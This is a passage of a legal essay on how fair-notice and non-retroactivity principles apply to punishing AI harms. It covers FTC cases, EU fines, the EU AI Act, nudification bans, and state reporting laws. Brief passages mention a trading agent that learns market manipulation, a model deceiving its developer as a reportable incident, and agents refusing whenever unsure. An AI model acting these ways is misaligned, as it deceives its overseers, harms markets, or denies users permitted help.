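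The commissioners approved the case 3–0, but all three were Democrats and both Republican seats were vacant, so the vote is weak evidence of bipartisan agreement.

The FTC's policy statement on biometric technology, which warned companies about this kind of harm, could not have given Rite Aid fair notice because it came out in May 2023, nearly three years after the company stopped using the technology. But Rite Aid had told employees to confront people, and sometimes call the police, in response to alerts, and it soon learned that alerts could be false. Under *Wyndham*, it could hardly argue that liability for wrongful searches was unforeseeable.

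The bias allegations were more novel. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* describes the case as the FTC's first use of its authority against algorithmic bias. If Rite Aid had fought the case, a court might have had to decide whether a higher error rate for Black or female customers is unfair under section 5, but the settlement left that question open.

Commissioner Bedoya nevertheless wanted other companies to learn from the order. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, Bedoya (2023) called it "a baseline" for what an algorithmic fairness programme should look like. For instance, if Rite Aid uses such a system again, it must test the system every year under realistic conditions. The order is much more specific than the one in *LabMD*, and useful to a company that wants to know what the FTC expects. But calling it a baseline treats a settlement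 almost as a rule, though other companies were not parties to it and no court had ruled on the theory behind it. Bedoya also urged legislators to put stronger protections in a statute.

### The review generator

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant, and one of its 43 functions wrote product reviews from a few keywords. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of breaking section 5 in two ways. It alleged that Rytr had given customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive shoppers, and that the function was unfair because it was likely to fill the internet with fake reviews and had almost no legitimate use. The FTC also alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, but its complaint did not identify any that had been posted.

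Rytr had already withdrawn the function. It admitted no wrongdoing but accepted an order not to sell any service for generating reviews. The commissioners approved the order by three to two in December.

The two Republican commissioners had dissented when the FTC announced the case. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traced the first theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled clothes as wool. The shops knew the truth but their customers did not, and the court held the manufacturer responsible. Later cases involved other products that were deceptive in themselves or had no honest use. An AI writing tool has honest uses, as pencils and printers do. Ferguson would hold the seller of such a tool liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. That standard is still easier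 to meet than the one for criminal complicity, which generally requires wanting the crime to succeed.

The other dissent, Holyoak (2024), *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, dealt with unfairness. Holyoak objected that the FTC had speculated about injury instead of proving it, and had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. For example, a dog owner reading a generated review of dog shampoo might remember to mention that the dog now sheds more. Holyoak also criticised the FTC for using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject. Other companies watch these settlements and may change their products out of fear, even though no judge has agreed with the agency.

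Consumer Reports (2024) supported the FTC's Rytr order and called the injury to consumers foreseeable. SIIA, a software industry association, warned of a "chilling effect" on AI companies in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024).

The FTC cancelled the order on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). Ferguson was now chairman, and the only other commissioner was Mark Meador, another Republican. According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the complaint had not described a violation of section 5, because it did not allege that Rytr knew of any deception or that anyone had published a false review. The FTC reasoned that, without a violation, the order protected nobody and burdened innovation, contrary to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had directed the agency to review its past orders.

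The dissenters had the better legal argument on the complaint as written, but the case against Rytr had some merit despite the cancellation. It is hard to think of an honest reason to generate 10,000 reviews. The FTC could have investigated whether Rytr had noticed customers doing this and what those customers did with the text, and it might then have met Ferguson's own test.

The episode shows that other companies can learn little about the law from a settlement. Within fifteen months, the agency drew opposite conclusions from the same statute and the same complaint, and the main change was in who ran the agency. A wider ban on retroactive punishment, such as the one Justice Thomas proposed in *Ellingburg*, would not solve this problem, because Section 5 was in force the whole time.

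### When a European fine counts as criminal

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking EU competition law, even if nobody has broken the law in that way before. Under the EU regulation that gives it this power, the fines are not criminal.

The European Court of Human Rights treats that label as only a starting point. It also considers the kind of offence and the possible penalty. These tests are called the *Engel* criteria, after *Engel v. Netherlands* (1976), a case about conscripts punished under Dutch military discipline. The court treated the cases of soldiers who risked months in a disciplinary unit as criminal, but not that of Engel, who had received two days' arrest.

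Even a small fine can count as criminal. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a driver who hit a parked car received a 60-mark fine that German law classed as regulatory. The European Court of Human Rights considered it criminal because the rule applied to all road users and the fine was meant to punish and deter. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the court took the same view of a €6 million fine from Italy's competition authority. Most large fines against AI companies would probably count as criminal too, since regulators impose them to punish and deter.

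A fine that counts as criminal must comply with Article 7. In *Žaja v. Croatia* (2016), the court found that a customs fine imposed on a driver violated the article, because the Croatian authorities had interpreted the relevant provision inconsistently and the driver could not have known which interpretation they would apply. The European Union is not a party to the Convention, but its Charter contains the same ban, and EU judges follow the Strasbourg case law.

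This gives European companies stronger formal protection than American ones, which rely on the looser notice standard for civil cases. The difference is smaller in practice, because Article 7 permits broad standards if a company could have foreseen liability with legal advice, and courts expect businesses to take such advice.

### New abuses and higher fines

EU law forbids a dominant company to abuse its position and gives only examples of abuse. In the 1990s, when the drug company AstraZeneca was about to lose patent protection for Losec, its best-selling ulcer medicine, it gave patent offices misleading information to obtain extra years of protection. In some countries it also withdrew its authorisation to sell Losec capsules, which made it harder for makers of cheaper copies to get approval. No earlier decision had treated either tactic as an abuse.

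The European Commission fined AstraZeneca €60 million in 2005 and said it had taken the novelty of the abuses into account. The EU's General Court reduced the fine to €52.5 million because the Commission had not proved part of its case. AstraZeneca argued that it should pay only a symbolic fine, at most, for conduct that nobody had condemned before. The Court of Justice disagreed in *AstraZeneca v. Commission* (2012). It reasoned that the company had deliberately tried to keep competitors out and should have expected this to be unlawful, even though no court had yet ruled on such tactics.

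In *Dansk Rørindustri v. Commission* (2005), makers of heating pipes that had run a cartel until 1996 argued that new guidelines had retroactively raised their fines. The Commission had published the guidelines in January 1998 and used them that October to fine the companies about €92 million in total. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban on retroactive punishment could apply to a change in guidelines, but it ruled against the companies. The law had always allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, and any business could foresee that the Commission might move closer to that limit. The companies would have had a much stronger case if the legislature had raised the limit itself after the cartel ended.

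Regulators reduce fines for new kinds of violation most when the law was uncertain. In 2001 the Commission fined Deutsche Post a symbolic €1,000 for intercepting mail from abroad, because no case law covered the practice. In 2014 it found that Motorola had abused its position by seeking a German court order against Apple over a patent needed for a mobile phone standard, although Apple was willing to pay for a licence. The Commission imposed no fine, because the EU courts had not ruled on such lawsuits and national courts disagreed about them.

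Suppose a dominant cloud company secretly slows down rival AI models that run on its servers. The tactic may be new, but the company would know it was sabotaging competitors, so *AstraZeneca* would support a substantial fine. Now suppose the company's AI assistant recommends the company's own services because it was trained on customer ratings that happened to favour them. If lawyers had disagreed about whether this was an abuse, the company could reasonably ask for the same treatment as Motorola.

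The distinction resembles Buell's test for new kinds of fraud and has the same weakness. Companies normally try to beat their competitors, so evidence that a company meant to take their customers does not show that it expected to break the law. Secrecy is better evidence of that expectation, as are false statements like those AstraZeneca made to the patent offices.

### Warnings before fines

A regulator can reduce the notice problem by saying what it expects before it punishes anyone. The easiest way is to issue guidance. The FTC's 2007 security guide helped defeat Wyndham's claim of surprise, even though the guide was not binding. But an agency can withdraw guidance as easily as it issued it, and cautious companies may follow advice that goes further than the law.

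The FTC can also send a company copies of earlier decisions that found a practice unlawful. If the company then knowingly engages in the same practice, it can face a fine for its first violation. In October 2021 the agency sent such notices about fake reviews and misleading endorsements to more than 700 companies. This method works poorly for new AI practices because the earlier decision must come from a contested case, not a settlement like Rite Aid's.

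A detailed rule gives clearer notice but takes longer to adopt. In August 2024, after nearly two years' work, the FTC adopted a rule against fake reviews that covers businesses buying reviews written by AI. This was about five weeks before the Rytr complaint, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. When the agency cancelled Rytr's order, it also wrote to companies reminding them of the rule, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus*. A business that knowingly buys fake reviews can now hardly claim it lacked notice, whatever the law says about the seller of the writing tool.

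Finally, a regulator can bring a first case without a fine, as the European Commission did against Motorola, and fine the next company that does the same. This is fair to the first company, but that company can keep what it earned, and its victims may get nothing. The next company also gets no clear warning until the first case ends. The Motorola case ended two years after the investigation opened. Rite Aid used its system for eight years and settled more than three years after it stopped.

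AI companies release new models several times a year, so the practice in the first case may be obsolete by the time the decision comes out. Regulators can limit this problem by stating the principle broadly enough to cover the next product, but the more broadly they state it, the less clearly companies know what to do. Leaving a first violation unpunished is much easier to accept for fake reviews than for a system that could kill people. For such dangers, lawmakers have reason to write the duties and fines into law beforehand, as the EU AI Act does.

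## How do rules made before any harm widen what can be punished?

Under the manslaughter ruling in *Rose*, a developer can be better off not testing an AI agent. A legislature can remove that advantage by making the test compulsory. Suppose a statute requires anyone who sells AI agents to hospitals to test whether the agents interfere with medical programs. A company that skipped the test would break the statute on the day of the sale. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone could have foreseen an agent silencing a heart monitor, or that the missing test caused a death.

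Lawyers call this *ex ante regulation*, meaning duties or prohibitions that apply before any harm occurs. It fits easily with the legality principle, because the state punishes the company for breaching a duty that already existed, even if no legislator imagined the harm that followed. But the penalty may bear little relation to the harm. A company that skipped the test and hurt nobody has broken the same duty as one whose agent killed twenty patients, although a court can usually consider the consequences when it sets the fine.

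### Dangerous acts, missing reports and unlicensed products

An *endangerment offence* is a crime of creating a serious risk, whether or not harm follows. Some, like the Arizona charge to which the Uber safety driver pleaded guilty, require proof that a particular person was in danger. Others treat a kind of conduct as dangerous in itself, so a drunk driver is guilty even on an empty road.

A reporting duty penalises a company for failing to report a fault. The company can report the fault and keep selling the product, so the duty does less to prevent harm directly. But regulators learn of the danger from the report, and the company can hardly claim in a later negligence case that the harm was unforeseeable.

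Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. A 1938 US law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, partly because of reports of nerve damage. Doctors connected the drug with severe birth defects only in late 1961. The law kept thalidomide off the American market even though neither Congress nor, at first, Kelsey had that harm in mind. But licensing also delays good products, and it depends on a regulator who understands what the applicant has made.

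An outright ban gives the clearest notice, since a company does not have to work out how much testing is enough. But it stops harmless uses of whatever it covers, so legislators need to know fairly precisely what they want to forbid.

### How much risk may a developer take?

The law cannot forbid every risk, or cars and nuclear power stations would be illegal. Continental criminal lawyers deal with this through the doctrine of *permissible risk*, which Sachoulidou examines in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*. The law allows a dangerous activity because society benefits from it, and requires certain precautions in return. If the activity causes harm even though everyone took those precautions, nobody has committed a crime, and the victim has to put up with the harm.

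The doctrine protects only developers who keep up with the state of the art. Lawmakers should also reconsider their permission if the precautions fail. Sachoulidou suggests that manufacturers might have to monitor their systems after sale, because they can predict and reduce risks better than users can. On this view, a company that tested its hospital agent properly and watched for faults afterwards would not be criminally liable for a death that nobody could have prevented, but it would lose that protection if it had skipped the tests.

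It is hard to decide how much risk to permit while AI is still new, whereas people have had a century to get used to the dangers of cars. Sachoulidou also worries about who will define the precautions, since private industry helps to write technical standards and may want to keep its costs down.

Some German scholars propose making it an endangerment offence to release an AI system that can keep learning without limit and lacks sufficient safeguards. Courts would then not have to work out which of the many people who designed, trained and used the system made the mistake that caused the harm. Sachoulidou thinks such an offence could discourage developers from building systems that improve with use, and could lead legislatures to criminalise too much. Most EU countries also develop little AI and may lack the expertise to draft such an offence, while the EU has only limited power to define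 crimes.

Sachoulidou still favours regulation first, with criminal law to support it. That order makes sense because "sufficient safeguards" is as vague as "reasonable care" until another rule specifies the safeguards.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the most extensive attempt to write such rules. It creates no crimes, but it backs its duties with large fines. Article 5 originally banned eight practices:

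- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour or character so that they suffer unjustified treatment;
- predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV;
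- inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

Only the first two mention significant harm. An employer who installs emotion-reading cameras breaks the Act even if no employee suffers.

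The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3 per cent, and for giving the authorities false information it is €7.5 million or 1 per cent. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million for a banned practice. Fines of this size would very probably count as criminal under the *Engel* criteria.

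Different parts of the Act apply from different dates, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of those dates. The table combines the original timetable with the new dates from PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* and the start of enforcement from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Date | What began or will begin to apply |
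|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Fines for breaking the bans; duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement by the Commission's AI Office; duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification systems; machine-readable marks on the output of generators already on sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and policing |
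| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI safety components in regulated products |

The bans took effect six months before the fines. A company that scored people's social behaviour in March 2025 and stopped in June broke the law, but it could argue that no penalty was in force at the time. The gap is longer for the duties on high-risk uses, which were due to start in August 2026 but were postponed. *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, from ComplexDiscovery, reports that the amendment appeared in the Official Journal only nine days before that date. An employer who uses a badly tested recruitment system in early 2027 may break discrimination or privacy law, but would not breach the postponed duties.

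### The ban on nudification apps

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. The original Article 5 did not mention such apps, and the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 for the Digital Omnibus was mainly about simplifying and delaying existing duties. Within weeks, users of the chatbot Grok were making sexual images of real people and posting them on X. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the resulting outrage as global.

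The best-known estimate, from a study quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), is that an image tool on a prominent social media site produced 3 million realistic sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The passage does not name the site, but the numbers match a published estimate for Grok. Both figures are extrapolated from a sample, and "sexualised" covers more than nudity.

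The European Parliament and the member states agreed on 7 May 2026 to ban AI "nudification" apps. The amendment took effect on 27 July, and the ban began to apply on 2 December. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the agreement forbids companies to sell AI systems made to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also forbids selling a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, and using a system to create them.

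The part about safety measures matters most for general image generators like Grok, because they were not built to undress people. This part sets a standard, so companies will argue about which filters are reasonable. But a company with good filters does not break the ban just because one determined user gets past them.

The EU went from scandal to ban in eleven months, which is quick for the EU and was possible partly because legislators were already considering a bill. Authorities still cannot use the ban to fine anyone for the images that prompted it.

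### Minnesota's broader ban

Minnesota's legislature passed its own ban, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in spring 2026 with one vote against it. The law bars anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" an image, which means producing a realistic picture of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part the original did not show. It exempts software that requires substantial technological or artistic skill from the user. People in the pictures can sue for up to three times their losses and for punitive damages. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If a court counted every image as a separate use, a hundred images could cost a company up to $50 million.

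The law covers only claims that arise on or after 1 August 2026, so it is not retroactive. Its text also gives companies fairly clear notice. Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued on 27 July, arguing instead that the law was too broad and violated the First Amendment.

*Nudification stories*, by Masnick and Moody, quotes a filing in which xAI points out that Minnesota's law does not mention consent, the company's state of mind or whether anyone shares the picture. The law also has no exception for art, medicine or political satire, and no protection for companies that police misuse. Its definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, so the company could break the law if a woman uploads a picture of herself in a sundress and asks to see herself in a bikini. In 2020 the state's highest court upheld a different law, against sharing intimate images without consent, partly because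 it contained many of the safeguards that this one lacks.

The state replies that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says, like a law against devices for breaking digital locks. It adds that the law is plainly valid as applied to child abuse images and that xAI already claims to forbid nudification. The comparison with lock-breaking devices is only partly convincing, because the law defines the forbidden function by what the finished picture shows. xAI's point about consent is hard to answer, and legislators could have addressed it by adding a few words to the law.

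The absence of a mental element is a harder question. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI reads the law as imposing liability whenever a user creates a covered image, whatever the company knew or intended. A court might decide that a company does not "allow" something it has tried hard to prevent, but the law does not state this. If the state had to prove knowledge, it would face the same difficulty that Florida's prosecutors have with OpenAI. The EU's wording avoids both problems by using a test of whether the safety measures were reasonable, but this makes the rule less certain.

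The US Justice Department took no side on whether to block the law, but told the court that it went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. On 4 September the trial judge refused to suspend the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he thought xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and he did not discuss whether the law was constitutional.

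On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Judges normally grant such an order only if they see a serious argument on the challenger's side, but this order does not identify one. The appeal was still pending in November, when Kosseff wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026) that it could clarify the limits on government regulation of AI. For now Minnesota cannot enforce the ban against xAI, even though the legislature passed it before the conduct it would punish.

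### Reporting duties in California and New York

California and New York have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

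Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely can count as such an incident, even if no one has been injured.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalties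 are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California's maximum penalty is also $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The same company could be fined far more for a banned practice under the EU AI Act. Reporting duties are at least easy to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a report arrived on time without resolving any engineering dispute.

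The duty to follow a published plan also addresses fair notice, because a company can hardly claim that it did not understand a rule it wrote itself. But this gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible. A developer that commits only to "appropriate testing" has much more room to argue that it kept its promise than one that commits to testing every model for hospital use.

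### Should breaking the rules be a crime?

The AI Act and the two state laws rely on fines and civil penalties. Some proposals would use criminal law before anyone has suffered harm. The most detailed is the *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto, 2025), from EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-funded programme that helps Latin American and Caribbean countries fight organised crime. Countries can copy or adapt the text, but it has no legal force until a legislature enacts it.

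Under the model law, a person who uses AI to find or manipulate a victim with intent to commit an offence is guilty "regardless of the result". A fraudster who had a chatbot search social media for lonely pensioners could be convicted before asking anyone for money. The model law would also make it a crime to design, sell or possess AI tools for committing the listed offences, and would increase the maximum sentence for crimes such as fraud and extortion when they are committed using AI.

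Ordinary developers are not liable for their customers' crimes if they have no effective knowledge of the illegal activity, or if they act promptly once they learn of it, and they have no general duty to monitor users. Courts may fine a company that refuses to give investigators data. Under the text, an AI system's complexity or autonomy is no excuse, but courts must consider the state of the art at the time of the events.

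The proposed wording needs work before any legislature adopts it. One provision covers programs designed "primarily" for crime, while the next limits the offence to technology whose "sole purpose" is crime. Suppose a developer builds a voice-cloning tool for telephone fraud and sells a few copies to audiobook publishers. Crime is the tool's main purpose but not its only one, so the developer's lawyer could not say with confidence whether selling it is an offence. The requirement that criminal law be clear is meant to prevent this uncertainty.

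The model law deals mostly with people who intend to commit crimes. In a 2024 discussion paper for the Council of Europe, Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez also consider careless companies. They suggest that states might penalise developers who violate obligations under the Council's convention on AI, especially if this produces false or hidden information that could affect human rights or democracy. Their examples include failing to be transparent about training data and disregarding privacy. They also suggest that supplying or using an AI system that the law already prohibits could be an offence. If EU countries followed that suggestion, a manager who knowingly sold a nudification app could be prosecuted, in addition to the company being fined.

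The paper gives the view of two independent experts, not the Council's position. Its second suggestion is safer because a criminal court could rely on a ban whose content is already fairly clear. The convention's obligations are addressed to governments and use broad terms such as "accountability". A company could not tell from that word which records to keep, so national legislatures would have to turn each obligation into a specific duty before anyone could be punished for breaking it. The paper recommends concentrating on the most serious crimes and on high-risk systems.

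### Agents that refuse to break the law

Another proposal would require developers to build AI agents that refuse to do anything that would be illegal for a human in the same position, so legislators would not have to list every dangerous act. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call this *law-following AI*. They argue that the law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights, and that agents should refuse illegal orders as a conscientious employee would. They consider such refusals especially important in government, where officials can restrain a ruler by refusing to carry out crimes.

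Rules made before any harm would take most of their content from the existing criminal code. In the earlier trading example, an agent told only to make money learns to place fake orders, and nobody is guilty because no human intended it. If the law required trading agents to refuse market manipulation, a regulator could test the agent before the firm used it and penalise the firm if it used one that failed. California's SB 53 already draws on existing crimes in a similar way. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

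This approach would be difficult to apply where a crime depends on intent. Placing an order and then cancelling it is legal unless the trader planned the cancellation from the start, so the law would have to define what counts as planning by an agent. Agents would also have to interpret unclear laws, and an agent that refused whenever it was unsure would be of little use to an honest business with an unusual request. Some laws are also unjust, and an agent that obeyed every law in a dictatorship might report dissidents.

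Law-following AI would also do little to close legality gaps. An agent that followed English criminal law perfectly in 2025 could have made a sexual deepfake of an adult on request, because only sharing one was a crime at the time. The proposal mainly helps with culpability gaps like the one in the trading example.

### Risks that nobody listed

Advance rules cover only risks that someone thought of, and the nudification ban suggests that they do not cover even all of those. An app that made fake nudes from photographs of women became notorious in 2019. The Almendralejo case, in which schoolchildren used such an app on their classmates, became public in September 2023, three months before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Legislators could have known about the risk, yet they left such apps off the list of banned practices. The Act required people to label deepfakes, but a label does little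 for a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her.

Supporters of regulation reply that a law can impose a general duty to look for risks. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires very large platforms to assess such risks before they introduce important new functions, with fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover for failing to do so. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. The duty to assess was already in force when the images appeared, so the Commission did not have to wait for the nudification ban. This is good evidence that a general duty can cover harm that a specific list missed.

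An advance rule's coverage depends on how it defines the risks. SB 53 concerns only catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The death of one hospital patient or millions of nudified photographs would fall outside that definition.

A general duty also brings back some of the uncertainty that specific rules remove. A regulator can easily show that a company made no assessment, but it is harder to show that an assessment was inadequate. Once a harm has happened, almost any assessment that missed it looks careless. X would have trouble claiming that nobody could have expected users to digitally undress women in photographs. But a company that assessed the risks properly and still missed a new danger has done what the duty required, so a regulator should not fine it.

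## Can a new law reach AI models released before it?

People had been using nudification apps for years when the EU's ban on them began to apply in December 2026. Authorities cannot use the ban to punish a developer for releasing such an app in 2024, but they can fine a business that uses the same app after the ban began to apply.

This distinction matters most for *open-weight* AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When the law changes, a company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model that others have already downloaded.

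### Liquor bought before prohibition

American courts dealt with a similar problem when states banned alcohol. Sig Samuels of Georgia kept whisky, wine and beer at home for his family and guests. He had bought most of it before 1907 and the rest legally in Florida before 1915. In 1917 Georgia made it illegal to keep liquor even at home. In September 1922 a deputy sheriff seized his stock, worth about $400, and Samuels sued to stop the sheriff from destroying it.

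Samuels argued that the 1917 law was an ex post facto law because he had bought the liquor lawfully. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925). Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the law penalised him "for continuing to possess the liquor" after the legislature had banned it, not for acquiring it. Unlawful possession is a *continuing offence*, a crime that goes on for as long as the conduct does. Samuels had had more than five years to get rid of his bottles.

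Justice Pierce Butler dissented on a different ground. He thought that a temperate man's private supply of liquor harmed nobody, so seizing it was arbitrary and deprived Samuels of his property without due process. His objection points to a real drawback of possession bans, since Georgia did not have to compensate Samuels for liquor he had bought legally. Under a similar ban on an AI model, someone who had downloaded it for free would lose little by deleting it, but a firm that had spent two years building a product on it would lose far more.

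Nobody had prosecuted Samuels, but an earlier case, *Barbour v. Georgia* (1919), involved a conviction. In November 1915 Georgia passed a law against keeping more than a gallon of wine, to take effect the following May. Barbour had more than that in June. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that he had bought it after the law passed but before it took effect, and upheld his conviction because he had notice at the time that keeping it would soon be a crime.

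### Conduct on both sides of a change in the law

Petr Rohlena repeatedly beat and abused his wife between 2000 and February 2006. On 1 June 2004 the Czech Republic made it an offence to abuse a person living under the same roof. Czech courts convicted him of that offence for the whole period and gave him a suspended sentence of two and a half years. He complained that they had applied the new law to four years of earlier conduct.

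The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of Article 7 in *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015). Czech law treated a series of similar attacks on the same victim as one offence, subject to the law in force at the time of the last attack. Czech courts had settled this before Rohlena first hit his wife, so he could have foreseen that the rule would apply to him. His earlier attacks were already crimes under older laws on assault and threats, and they met the definition of the new offence. He would have received at least the same sentence if the courts had judged the earlier and later attacks separately.

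A prosecutor could not rely on *Rohlena* if the earlier conduct had been legal. In *Veeber v. Estonia (No. 2)* (2003), the Strasbourg court found a violation because Estonian courts had convicted a man of tax offences partly for acts that were not yet criminal when he did them. If publishing an AI model was legal in March, a prosecutor cannot charge the publication under an offence created in June by treating everything since March as a single course of conduct.

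### One model and five people

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model in March that is unusually good at finding ways into hospital computers. A ban on such models takes effect in June. In September someone uses a copy to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital has to cancel surgeries.

The first possible defendant is a developer who published the model in March and took the files down in May. A new offence of releasing such a model cannot apply, even though the harm came after the ban, because Article 7 depends on when the person acted. German law expressly dates a crime by the offender's act, not its result. Prosecutors could still charge the developer with an offence that existed in March, such as manslaughter if a patient died, but they would have to prove all its elements. A legislature might also make the developer pay compensation, as Congress did with companies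 that had dumped toxic waste.

The June law could also give this developer a new duty, such as telling hospitals which weaknesses the model exploits. In *Samuels*, Taft relied on *Chicago & Alton Railroad v. Tranbarger* (1915), which concerned a Missouri law that required railways to put drains through embankments they had already built. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because it punished the railway for leaving its embankment undrained after the law passed. But the railway still controlled its embankment, and it would be unfair to punish a developer for failing to delete copies it doesn't control from strangers' computers.

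If the developer leaves the files online, prosecutors can charge it with supplying the model from June onwards, provided the offence is worded to cover this. If the law forbids "making available" a dangerous model, it clearly covers files that anyone can still download. If it forbids only "publishing" one, the developer can argue that publication was complete in March.

A website that copied the files in April and still offers them is in the same position, except that a large hosting site may not know what it is storing. Legislatures often protect hosts until someone tells them about illegal material.

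A person who downloaded the model in March and merely keeps it commits a crime only if the legislature bans possession. *Samuels* suggests such a ban would not be an ex post facto law. The ban might instead face a First Amendment challenge if courts treated model files as speech.

The user is the easiest to punish. The break-in happened in September, so it does not matter that the user downloaded the model before the ban. Breaking into a computer was also a crime long before June.

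The table shows who could be guilty of each kind of offence if it first took effect in June, assuming everyone knows what the model can do.

| | Releasing a model | Making it available | Possessing it | Using it to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who stopped in May | No | No | Only if it kept a copy | No |
| Developer who still hosts the files | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Site that mirrors them | No | Yes | Yes | No |
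| Person who keeps a copy | No | No | Yes | No |
| User | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A ban that covered only new releases would therefore reach none of the five. It would apply to the developer only if the developer released another version after June.

### Older systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats older AI differently depending on which part of the Act applies. The main transitional rules are in Article 111, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

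The Act's bans also apply to older systems. But it is somewhat unclear how the new ban applies to a developer who was already selling a nudification app, because it covers "placing on the market", which the Act defines as first making a system available in the EU. A developer who did this in November 2026 might argue that the ban does not cover later sales of the same app. That reading would defeat much of the ban's purpose, but no court has had time to rule on it. The ban on using such apps is clearer, but it does not cover people who use them for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law has to cover cases such as a teenager making a fake nude from a classmate's photograph.

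The ban also requires companies to correct misuse that they observe or learn about. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, states in its preamble that corrective measures must be reasonable for the system, given how the developer distributed it, for example as an open-source release. A developer who runs an image generator through a website can block an abusive user, but one who published the model's files usually cannot.

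The Act's rules are much more lenient for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. For most of these systems, the duties begin in December 2027. A system already on the market when its duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

According to the 2026 amendment, the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. If a company sells its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, it can sell identical copies to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. A competitor that enters the market in January 2028 must meet them from its first sale. This gives companies a reason to launch early and to put off major improvements, including ones that would make a program safer. The advantage may not last long,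 since AI products that never change soon become outdated.

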